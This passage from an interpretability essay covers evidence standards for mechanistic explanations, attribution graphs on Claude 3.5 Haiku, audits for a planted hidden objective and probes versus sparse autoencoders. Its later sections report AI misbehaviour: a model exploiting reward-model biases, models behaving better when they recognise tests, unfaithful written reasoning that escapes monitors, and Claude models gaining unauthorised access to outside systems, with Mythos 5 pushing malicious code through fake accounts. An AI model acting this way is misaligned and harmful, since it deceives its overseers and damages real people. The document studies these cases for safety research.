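Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that each neuron's input from either shuffle took only a few distinct values. Suppose the shuffle that happens first moves the card at position 5 to position $j$, and the other moves the card at position $i$ to position 1. Together they move a card from 5 to 1 exactly when $i=j$. A neuron can check this by adding one number for $i$ and one for $j$:

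| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number added for $i$ | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Number added for $j$ | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The sum is 0 when the positions match and nonzero when they don't. The neuron outputs 0 if the sum is negative, so a second neuron with the signs reversed detects those cases. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of start and end positions, are enough to identify any shuffle. The shuffles that move a given card to the same place form a coset, which gives this account its name.

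Over 99.2% of the neurons in Stander and colleagues' networks showed some concentration on cosets. Removing the rest left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks. As the researchers expected, reversing the sign of one shuffle's contribution cut accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They also showed that counting the cosets two shuffles share would produce logits that correlate with Chughtai and colleagues' formula.

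### The test that neither team ran

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, re-examined both accounts on 100 newly trained networks. They found that both teams had described real properties of individual neurons but had missed how the neurons work together. In the most common case, the matrices rearrange five evenly spaced vectors the way a shuffle rearranges five cards. Each neuron uses one of these vectors for the left input and one for the right, and the full mechanism needs all 25 combinations.

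This account explains why the networks seemed to use both matrices and cosets. It also explains why networks learn one of the possible sets of matrices much more often than another of the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The more common set needs 5 vectors and so at least 25 neurons, while the rarer one needs 10 vectors and at least 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues then turned the explanations into compact proofs of accuracy. They built an idealised network that follows an explanation exactly and calculated how far its logits for right answers exceed those for wrong ones. If that margin is larger than the maximum possible difference between the real network's logits and the idealised ones, the real network must be right too. The coset account gave a guaranteed accuracy of 0% for every network. With their own account, they certified at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100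 networks, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. They could certify nothing for most of the others, and in many of those they could see that the neurons didn't fit their description.

A bound of 0% doesn't refute the coset account, since the proof may be too crude, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. It is more telling that Stander and colleagues' interventions gave results in the same direction when repeated on a network that the coset account can't describe. The interventions would have ruled out some wrong explanations, but their results were weak evidence for the coset account.

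Chughtai and colleagues tested the inputs to the matrix multiplication and its results, but didn't explain how the neurons could multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues described what each neuron responds to, but many different sets of weights would fit that description, including some that wouldn't solve the task. Neither team replaced the whole hidden layer with what its explanation predicted to check whether the network still worked, or tried its tests on a network known to work differently. Stander and colleagues did note that replacing the neurons' ReLU function with an absolute value lowered the loss, which the matrix account doesn't predict. But that account doesn't predict the opposite either, because it doesn't specify how the neurons multiply matrices.

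### When agreement between methods counts

Bayes' rule shows how much two successful tests should raise confidence in an explanation $H$:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E_1,E_2)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E_1,E_2)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\cdot\frac{P(E_1\mid H)}{P(E_1\mid \text{not }H)}\cdot\frac{P(E_2\mid H,E_1)}{P(E_2\mid \text{not }H,E_1)}.$$

The last two fractions are likelihood ratios. Each compares how likely a test result is if the explanation is right with how likely it is if the explanation is wrong. Suppose a researcher starts 30% confident in the explanation, which is odds of 0.43 to 1. A result with a ratio of 5 raises the odds to 2.1, or 68%. A result with a ratio of 4 from a second, independent test then raises them to 8.6, or about 90%.

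The final fraction takes the first result as given, so it depends on how much the tests overlap. Suppose a right explanation passes the second test 90% of the time and a wrong one passes it 22.5% of the time. The ratio is 90/22.5 = 4. But if both tests have the same flaw, a wrong explanation that passed the first will probably pass the second too, perhaps 75% of the time. The ratio is then only 90/75 = 1.2, and confidence rises from 68% to 72%.

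Nobody knows the real ratios for tests on neural networks, so these numbers are only illustrative. They still give a reason to ask what would make each method fail. Two patching experiments on the same prompts could both fail because of the same odd feature of those prompts. An analysis of the weights doesn't depend on the prompts, so if it agrees with the first patching experiment, it adds more confidence than a second one would.

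The ratio also depends on which rival explanation the researcher has in mind. Periodic embeddings are strong evidence against a memorised table, but the Clock and the Pizza both predict them, so the ratio between those two is about 1. Finding more periodic structure wouldn't help to choose between them, but checking whether the logits depend on $a-b$ would.

### Three ways to grade a claim

Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the dispute over shuffles as a reason to agree on what makes one explanation better than another. Their framework lists virtues drawn from the philosophy of science. They give most weight to simplicity, to being hard to vary, and to fruitfulness, which is success on data that nobody had when they proposed the explanation. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit improves

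$$\log(\text{accuracy})-\text{complexity}.$$

Accuracy here means the probability that the explanation assigns to the observed data. If an exception for one input raises the log probability by 3 bits but takes 10 bits to describe, it isn't worth adding. They find that circuit explanations do well on falsifiability but rarely account for several behaviours with the same parts. Researchers can often improve a sparse autoencoder's fit by adding features, which makes its explanations easy to vary.

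These virtues help to rank rival explanations, but they can favour an incomplete one. Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm was simple and covered both modular addition and shuffles, so it would have scored well on unifying different tasks. The framework has no rule for weighing that unity against an unexplained intermediate step.

The Mechanistic Validity project instead grades how much evidence a claim has. Its page *Verdicts* defines five tiers, each of which also requires everything in the tiers below:

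| Tier | Main evidence required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A precise, testable claim and at least one measurement | A feature that is active mostly on nouns |
| Causally suggestive | Removing the mechanism changes the behaviour more than removing random parts of the same size | The circuit for Mary and John, as first tested |
| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism is enough to produce the behaviour and affects it more than other behaviours | GPT-2's circuit for comparing years |
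| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the mechanism also appears on new kinds of prompt or in other model sizes | Induction heads |
| Validated (within scope) | Every part has an explanation, a new numerical prediction has come true, and someone has tested where the claim stops holding | Modular addition |

A claim's weakest kind of evidence sets its tier, so an impressive set of interventions can't make up for an unreliable measurement. New evidence can also lower a claim's tier. The verdicts "disconfirmed" and "underdetermined" are separate from the ranking. "Underdetermined" is for cases where several explanations fit about equally well, and it would have been fair for the shuffle networks in early 2024.

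The top grade for modular addition looks generous by the project's own rules. Nanda and colleagues had no good formula for 79 of the 512 neurons, and Yip and colleagues later had to work out how neurons in a similar network perform the calculation. The grade is easier to defend as a judgement on the whole line of work than on the 2023 paper alone. It also applies only to the network Nanda and colleagues studied, since many of Zhong and colleagues' networks worked differently. Still, the tiers are useful because readers can see which evidence is missing and argue about it.

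In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) focus more on what happens after publication. Replications, failed tests and small corrections often end up in forum posts and chat servers, where few people find them. They propose a shared platform that would attach such results to the original claims and record which claims depend on which others, so that readers could see what a refuted result had supported. The community would also use the platform to develop guidelines for auditors. The paper's initial examples include testing on random or complete sets of data instead of chosen examples, running each method on a random network, and using an intervention to follow up any correlation.

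Lan and colleagues warn that a study can pass a checklist and still be wrong, and that nobody should rely on the guidelines until people have tested them in practice. The dispute over shuffles supports the first warning, because both teams could have met the requirements for causal tests and complete data. Continuous review would have helped only if somebody had done the work that Wu and colleagues did, and the proposal depends on enough people volunteering for such work. Barez and colleagues propose another framework, with five dimensions, so the field does not yet have a common standard.

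### A checklist in order

The steps below are ordered so that tests that can refute a claim with little work come before those that take more. If a claim fails a step, the researcher should revise it and start again from the first step.

1. Write down the claim, the inputs it covers, and the most plausible rival. Find a result that the two would predict differently. If there isn't one yet, the claim should cover only what both have in common.
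2. Look for the predicted pattern, and repeat the search on networks with random weights.
3. Remove the proposed mechanism, then keep it and remove everything else. Compare both results with those for random parts of the same size.
4. Run the test from step 1 that separates the claim from its rival.
5. Run the same tests on a network that is known to work differently. If it passes too, the tests are weak evidence for the claim.
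6. Replace the network's own calculation with the explanation's, including the nonlinear steps, and measure what changes. List the parts that have no explanation.
7. Add a method that would fail for different reasons, such as an analysis of weights after experiments on activations.
8. Repeat the work on networks from other training runs and report how many fit.
9. If the network is small enough, try to prove a bound on its accuracy from the explanation.
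10. Grade the claim by its weakest step, publish the code and the failed tests, and lower the grade if later evidence calls for it.

Few studies will complete all ten steps. A study that stops at step 3 can still be worth publishing, as long as its wording matches. "The network represents numbers on circles" needs much less support than "the network adds by the Clock algorithm", and "neural networks add by the Clock algorithm" is false. These examples use results from the networks above:

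| Strength | Model wording |
|---|---|
| Weak | "In this network, the embeddings vary periodically with the input number, almost entirely at six frequencies. Several procedures would produce this pattern, and we have not tested whether the network uses it." |
| Moderate | "Removing any of five frequencies from the logits raises the loss significantly, and removing everything else lowers it. The network relies on these frequencies to add modulo 113. We have not yet compared the Clock with the Pizza." |
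| Strong | "For 45 of the 100 networks we trained to combine shuffles of five cards, our explanation gives a proof of at least 95% accuracy over all 14,400 inputs, in about a third of the time needed to check them all. We could not get a useful bound from the earlier explanations. Our explanation does not hold for many of the remaining networks." |

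## Judging explanations of large language models

The proofs about shuffle networks cover every possible input, but nobody can try every prompt on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in October 2024. Researchers who study models of this size therefore usually explain one answer at a time. They then have to judge how much the explanation leaves out, whether it applies to other prompts, and whether it achieves anything a simpler method couldn't.

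### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps by which a model arrives at one token on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the method at Anthropic, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Haiku. It has five steps:

1. Train transcoders on the model's MLPs. The largest set for Haiku has 30 million features. Using the transcoders' predictions in place of the MLPs gives a "replacement model".
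2. Choose a prompt and correct the replacement model on it. The researchers add back the difference between each MLP's real output and the predicted one, as an "error node". They also fix the attention patterns and the rescaling at their real values.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one.
4. Prune the features and connections that have little influence on the answer.
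5. Read the passages that activate the remaining features, label them, and group the ones with related meanings by hand.

Fixing the attention patterns makes step 3 simple, because the direct effect of a source feature $s$ on a target $t$ is then just

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the total strength of the direct paths between them. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 2 × 1.5 = 3 from a Texas feature, 4 × (−0.5) = −2 from another feature, and 1 from an error node. The total is 2. Without the error node it would be 1, so the features with labels account for only half of it. Error nodes have no incoming connections, so the graph can't show where their contribution came from.

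On the chosen prompt, the corrected replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original because the researchers added whatever was missing, so the match isn't evidence for the explanation. The replacement model's performance without corrections is a better guide. For an 18-layer test model, the best uncorrected replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had excluded the prompts the original got wrong and the easiest ones, where it was more than 80% confident.

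With the usual settings, pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and lowers the explained share of the behaviour by 20%. What remains can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so the short diagrams that people see summarise it further.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it provides hypotheses about Haiku, which Lindsey and colleagues test by changing features in Haiku itself. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph shows Dallas features activating Texas features, which combine with "say a capital" features to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

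The researchers chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects of their interventions, which makes the results more convincing. But some of the agreement between those effects and the graph is automatic. During an intervention, the researchers hold the activations in earlier layers at values that already include the change, so the direct effects within those layers have to match the graph. They therefore give most weight to the effect on Haiku's answer.

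### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

When Haiku adds 36 and 59, its attribution graph shows two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other works out the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two routes together give the right answer without carrying. The estimate can be rough because numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart, so an error of less than 5 doesn't change the answer.

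Lindsey and colleagues labelled these features by recording their activations on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the "6 plus 9" feature was also active outside arithmetic problems. One case was a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation started at minute 6 and the earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. Another was an academic citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Haiku had to predict the year, 1995. Replacing the feature in the citation with the one for "9 plus 9" changed Haiku's answer to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit. This result is stronger evidence than the graph alone, because it confirms a specific numerical prediction on a very different kind of text.

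When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1, and added the tens. They also traced how it produced the 95 in that conversation and found the same two routes. They suggest that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data but learns to do arithmetic by a separate process, so its explanation needn't match its method.

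The graph can't rule out that Haiku also carries a 1 somewhere. Such a step could be hidden in the error nodes or in the attention patterns, which the graph takes as given. But the features in the graph are enough to show that Haiku's description is a poor account of how it got 95.

A mismatch like this matters more when people rely on the written reasoning. In another case, the graph showed Haiku working backwards from a target answer to an intermediate value that would lead to it, although the written calculation appeared to run forwards.

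### How often the method succeeds

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even those capture only a small fraction of what Haiku does. When Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, they found features for the rhyming word active before the line began in only about half of the poems. In the other half, Haiku may not plan the rhyme in advance, or the transcoders may lack the features that would show the planning.

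The largest planned omission concerns attention, because the graph records what information moves from one position to another but not why the model moved it. For example, when the test model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph shows three clear paths from the initials of the last three words, while "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affects which positions the attention heads attend to, which the graph leaves out. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of features.

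Outsiders can now check this kind of work on models with public weights. Neuronpedia reports that several groups have re-implemented attribution graphs, with software that supports small models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Tracing is fairly quick once the transcoders exist. Lindsey and colleagues say the overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours, though testing it can take longer.

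Because of the low success rate, failing to find a problem is weak evidence that a model is safe, though finding one can be much more informative. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and the method would expose a dangerous model 30% of the time. If the investigator finds nothing, the chance falls only to 0.07/0.97, or about 7%. Lindsey and colleagues likewise say that failing to find a problem would justify only a very modest change of opinion.

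### Searching for a planted objective

One way to measure whether such tools help is to hide a problem in a model and ask people to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such an exercise at Anthropic, the one Amodei cited, and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

Researchers trained a version of Haiku on invented documents describing 52 biases that reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, supposedly have. One such bias was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit all but five of these biases, and the finished model exploited those five as well. This suggested that it had acquired a general objective of doing whatever it had learned that reward models favour, not just a list of habits.

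Four teams then had three days to investigate the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three could use its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model and did not find it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and attempts to provoke revealing answers.

The three successful teams had the model's training data as well as its weights, and that data included documents describing the biases the model exploited. No team had the data without interpretability tools, so the experiment cannot separate the tools' contribution from the data's. The fourth team tested the model only from outside and failed, but one failure is weak evidence of how often behavioural testing would fail. A follow-up study compared eight techniques, although its investigators already knew the answer and so knew what to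 look for.

Lindsey and colleagues later examined the same kind of model with attribution graphs. They expected features for reward-model biases to be active only when a bias was relevant, but the features were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant. This suggests that looking for features that are active whenever the assistant speaks, whatever the topic, could be a practical way to audit models with unknown objectives. Nobody has shown how well this would work on an objective that arose by accident. Training on thousands of documents about one topic may leave a much clearer trace than ordinary training would.

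### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

In a more controlled comparison, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect from a model's activations whether a user's request had harmful intent (*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, 2025). They trained several classifiers on one set of prompts and tested them on different kinds of prompts, including attempts to get around the model's safety training.

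| Classifier | Training-type prompts | New kinds of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One autoencoder feature | Poor fit | Worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Good fit | Clearly worse than the linear probe |

Training the autoencoder on conversations closed about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations than on the originals, so the autoencoder had probably discarded some of the information about harmful intent.

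Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recall in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had expected the opposite result, with a classifier built from readable features holding up better on unfamiliar prompts. This was reasonable because a person can inspect a few named features and remove any that look accidental. But a feature with a sensible name can still miss cases, as the "starts with S" feature missed "short", and a classifier built from 20 such features misses the same cases they do.

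Harmful requests are easy to label, which gives probes an advantage in this comparison. In the auditing game, the teams couldn't have trained a probe for the hidden objective because they didn't know what it was. Nanda, Engels and colleagues still consider autoencoders useful for discovering things that researchers weren't looking for, but probes worked better for a known property with plenty of labelled examples.

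### Explaining misbehaviour in released models

Planted problems and labelled datasets are artificial, but internal evidence has also helped with a problem that developers encountered in practice. Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but Sonnet 4.5 had also become much better at recognising tests, so the score might have reflected that ability instead of how the model behaves outside them.

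Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activations that represents being in an evaluation. When they subtracted it during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%. The team inferred that recognising the tests had kept the rate down, which no one could have established from the 0% score alone.

The 8% figure is less certain than the direction of the change. As with any steering, some of the increase might come from general disruption. Steering by the same amount in random directions would help check this. The true rate could also be higher if the subtraction removed only part of the model's awareness. Even so, Nanda said in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that the case had influenced how he thinks the field should work. A simple vector had fixed an evaluation that Anthropic needed at the time, without anyone reverse-engineering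 the model.

Investigations in 2026 had to explain more serious behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during security tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the open internet.

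Anthropic found the incidents by searching text. It found three in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. In a wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts, a first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found no other cases as serious as these four.

Finding out what a model did is a different task from finding out why. If a model mistook the real systems for part of the simulation, it followed its instructions, and the remedy is mainly to build better tests. If it represented the systems as real and attacked them anyway, the problem lies in the model. The commands in the transcript could be identical in both cases. The model's written reasoning may indicate which explanation is right, but the addition example shows why one might want to check that reasoning against the activations.

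The most serious case came to light in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. This time the evaluators enabled internet access on purpose and switched off the usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model exceeded the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to AISI, no real-world harm resulted.

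AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on the same day in October. Both treat the incident as a failure of alignment as well as security, because better isolation would have contained Mythos 5 but wouldn't explain why it attempted the attack. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved or because the models were more aware of being evaluated.

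More tests of the same kind won't settle that disagreement, since both explanations predict good behaviour in tests. The experiment on Sonnet 4.5 suggests suppressing the newer models' awareness of evaluation instead. If the aggressive behaviour came back, awareness would be the better explanation. If it didn't, that would favour training, provided the researchers could show that they had suppressed the awareness.

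### DeepMind and Anthropic change course

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had given up complete reverse engineering as its main aim. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. Nanda believes the obstacles are too great to overcome before competition pushes companies to deploy AI at or above human level.

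The team now works on what it calls pragmatic interpretability. It starts from a problem that matters for safety and picks a "proxy task", an objective test of progress on that problem, such as reducing the effect of evaluation awareness. It then tries the simplest method first. The team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, which it judged by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of features. Looking back, it couldn't say how much a somewhat smaller reconstruction error mattered. It learned more in less time from the test on harmful requests.

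The DeepMind team acknowledges that more ambitious work might still succeed and doesn't ask everyone to stop. The strongest objection to the team's approach is that a proxy task can reward the wrong thing. A reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, accepts that judging interpretability tools by a chosen measure of usefulness is appealing but argues that it doesn't work. A steering vector that lowers the measured rate of misbehaviour passes such a test even if it only makes the misbehaviour harder to detect. The team's rule for choosing a proxy is to ask whether success on it would change their minds about the larger goal. That helps, but it relies on the judgement of the people choosing. Choosing only projects with foreseeable benefits can also exclude valuable basic research, since the people who make basic discoveries often can't say in advance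 what they will be good for.

Anthropic's team followed a year later. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main goal had historically been to understand models fully by breaking them into readable components. Over the past year it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic science, including describing a model's cognition at several levels of abstraction instead of always starting from the smallest parts.

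The first reason Lindsey gives is that written reasoning may reveal less than it used to. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that reads only text will miss any reasoning the model doesn't write out. Another reason is that developers need to explain incidents like those of 2026 to the public and prevent them from happening again. Anthropic also wants to predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour in situations the training didn't cover.

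Nanda, Engels and colleagues at DeepMind changed direction partly because earlier work had disappointed them, while Lindsey mostly describes needs that have become more urgent. Neither announcement shows that full understanding is impossible.

A probe that monitors activations for misaligned reasoning that the model doesn't write out needs examples to learn from, and real ones are rare and hard to recognise. Developers may have to create artificial examples, and a probe that detects those could still miss real cases.

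### Whether to keep aiming for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI, whose team trained the weight-sparse transformers, argues for continuing this work. He says that understanding a mechanism helps most when several explanations fit a model's outward behaviour, such as when a model might be either scheming or making mistakes. He also expects such understanding to carry over to future models better than methods tuned to current ones. He rejects the criticism that ambitious work has no way to measure progress, because researchers can look for ever smaller circuits that still perform a task after everything else has been ablated.

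That last measure is useful, but a flawed explanation can still score well on it. The circuit for names in GPT-2 scored well on faithfulness before a harder search showed how much it left out, and in tiny networks thousands of different explanations passed at the same time. Gao's best circuits come from small models that his team trained to be easy to interpret, not from models like Haiku.

In an AI Frontiers essay that calls mechanistic interpretability a "misguided quest", Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue against trying to understand large models this way. They compare the models to brains and the weather, complex systems that people don't expect to explain part by part. They also doubt that a compact account of a large model is possible, partly because its weights can take up terabytes. One of their examples is a DeepMind study of how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters,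 answers multiple-choice questions. After months of work, researchers had identified the attention heads that pick the letter of the right answer, but their account held only partly when they replaced the usual letters with random ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott would instead work from the top down, first finding and controlling the activations that correspond to whole concepts, such as honesty.

The evidence from Haiku partly supports them. Lindsey and colleagues call the model's complexity their most consistent finding and say that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe its mechanisms faithfully. But people often use descriptions that are too large for anyone to hold in mind. No engineer knows every line of a large operating system, but engineers can still find the lines that cause a fault. A complete description of a language model could be useful in the same way if it were accurate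 and easy to search.

How complete a mechanistic explanation has to be depends on the question. A partial explanation can show why Mythos 5 created fake accounts, because that question is about one decision. Even a good partial explanation can't rule out a hidden objective, because an unexamined part of the model could contain one. Top-down methods have the same limitation, since they find only the concepts that researchers think to look for.

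### Giving the work to AI agents

Fully understanding a model would take far more work than human researchers can do, so some of them hope that AI agents will do most of it. Cammarata recommends studying neurons and circuits directly and running experiments "at agentic scale" to test the explanations. His optimism therefore depends on abundant AI labour as well as on his view that neurons are readable. Barez and colleagues list automated interpretability as one of six directions for the field, alongside the pragmatic and ambitious ones, and propose guardrails for it.

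Early automated explanations often failed careful checks. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the descriptions of GPT-2 neurons that GPT-4 wrote for OpenAI's project. They checked whether each neuron was active on all the text that fitted its description and on no other text. They also changed the neuron's activation to see whether the model then behaved as if the described concept had changed. Even the highest-scoring descriptions had high error rates, and changing the neurons they described had little or no such effect.

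Newer agents, such as Goodfire's, describe neurons better. Explaining a whole behaviour is harder, and automation of that task was still limited when *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* appeared. The paper's method automatically groups and labels the features in attribution graphs, replacing the manual work in step 5. The paper tests it on short factual prompts with Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. The method doesn't yet explain attention, and causal tests of its labels were still only planned.

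Anthropic has also had agents carry out whole audits, using interpretability tools among others. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues gave an agent the model from the auditing game. The agent found the model's hidden objective in 13% of attempts. When a second agent combined the findings of many attempts, the success rate rose to 42%.

Repeating an investigation helps only if the investigator can tell which answer is right. If each attempt succeeds independently 13% of the time, ten attempts will include at least one success about 75% of the time ($1-0.87^{10}$). The investigator would still have to reject up to nine wrong answers, some of which may be persuasive. The organisers of the auditing game could mark the answers because they knew the truth, but nobody has known answers to check against for Mythos 5.

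Those agents ran on models from 2025, and current models are much more capable, so 13% probably understates what agents can do now. Their explanations still need to be checked, because an agent that writes more convincingly also makes its wrong explanations harder to spot. If the same model proposes an explanation, designs the experiment and grades the result, it may make related mistakes at each step, in which case two tests provide little more evidence than one.

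Before researchers trust an AI agent to explain a model that nobody understands, they can test whether it works out a network's mechanism or recalls a published explanation. They could give it networks whose circuits they already know, such as the 86 in InterpBench, and include some that they have secretly altered so that the familiar explanation is wrong. An agent that describes the altered networks correctly is working out the mechanism, while one that gives the familiar explanation for all of them has probably recognised the task and repeated what it learned from papers.
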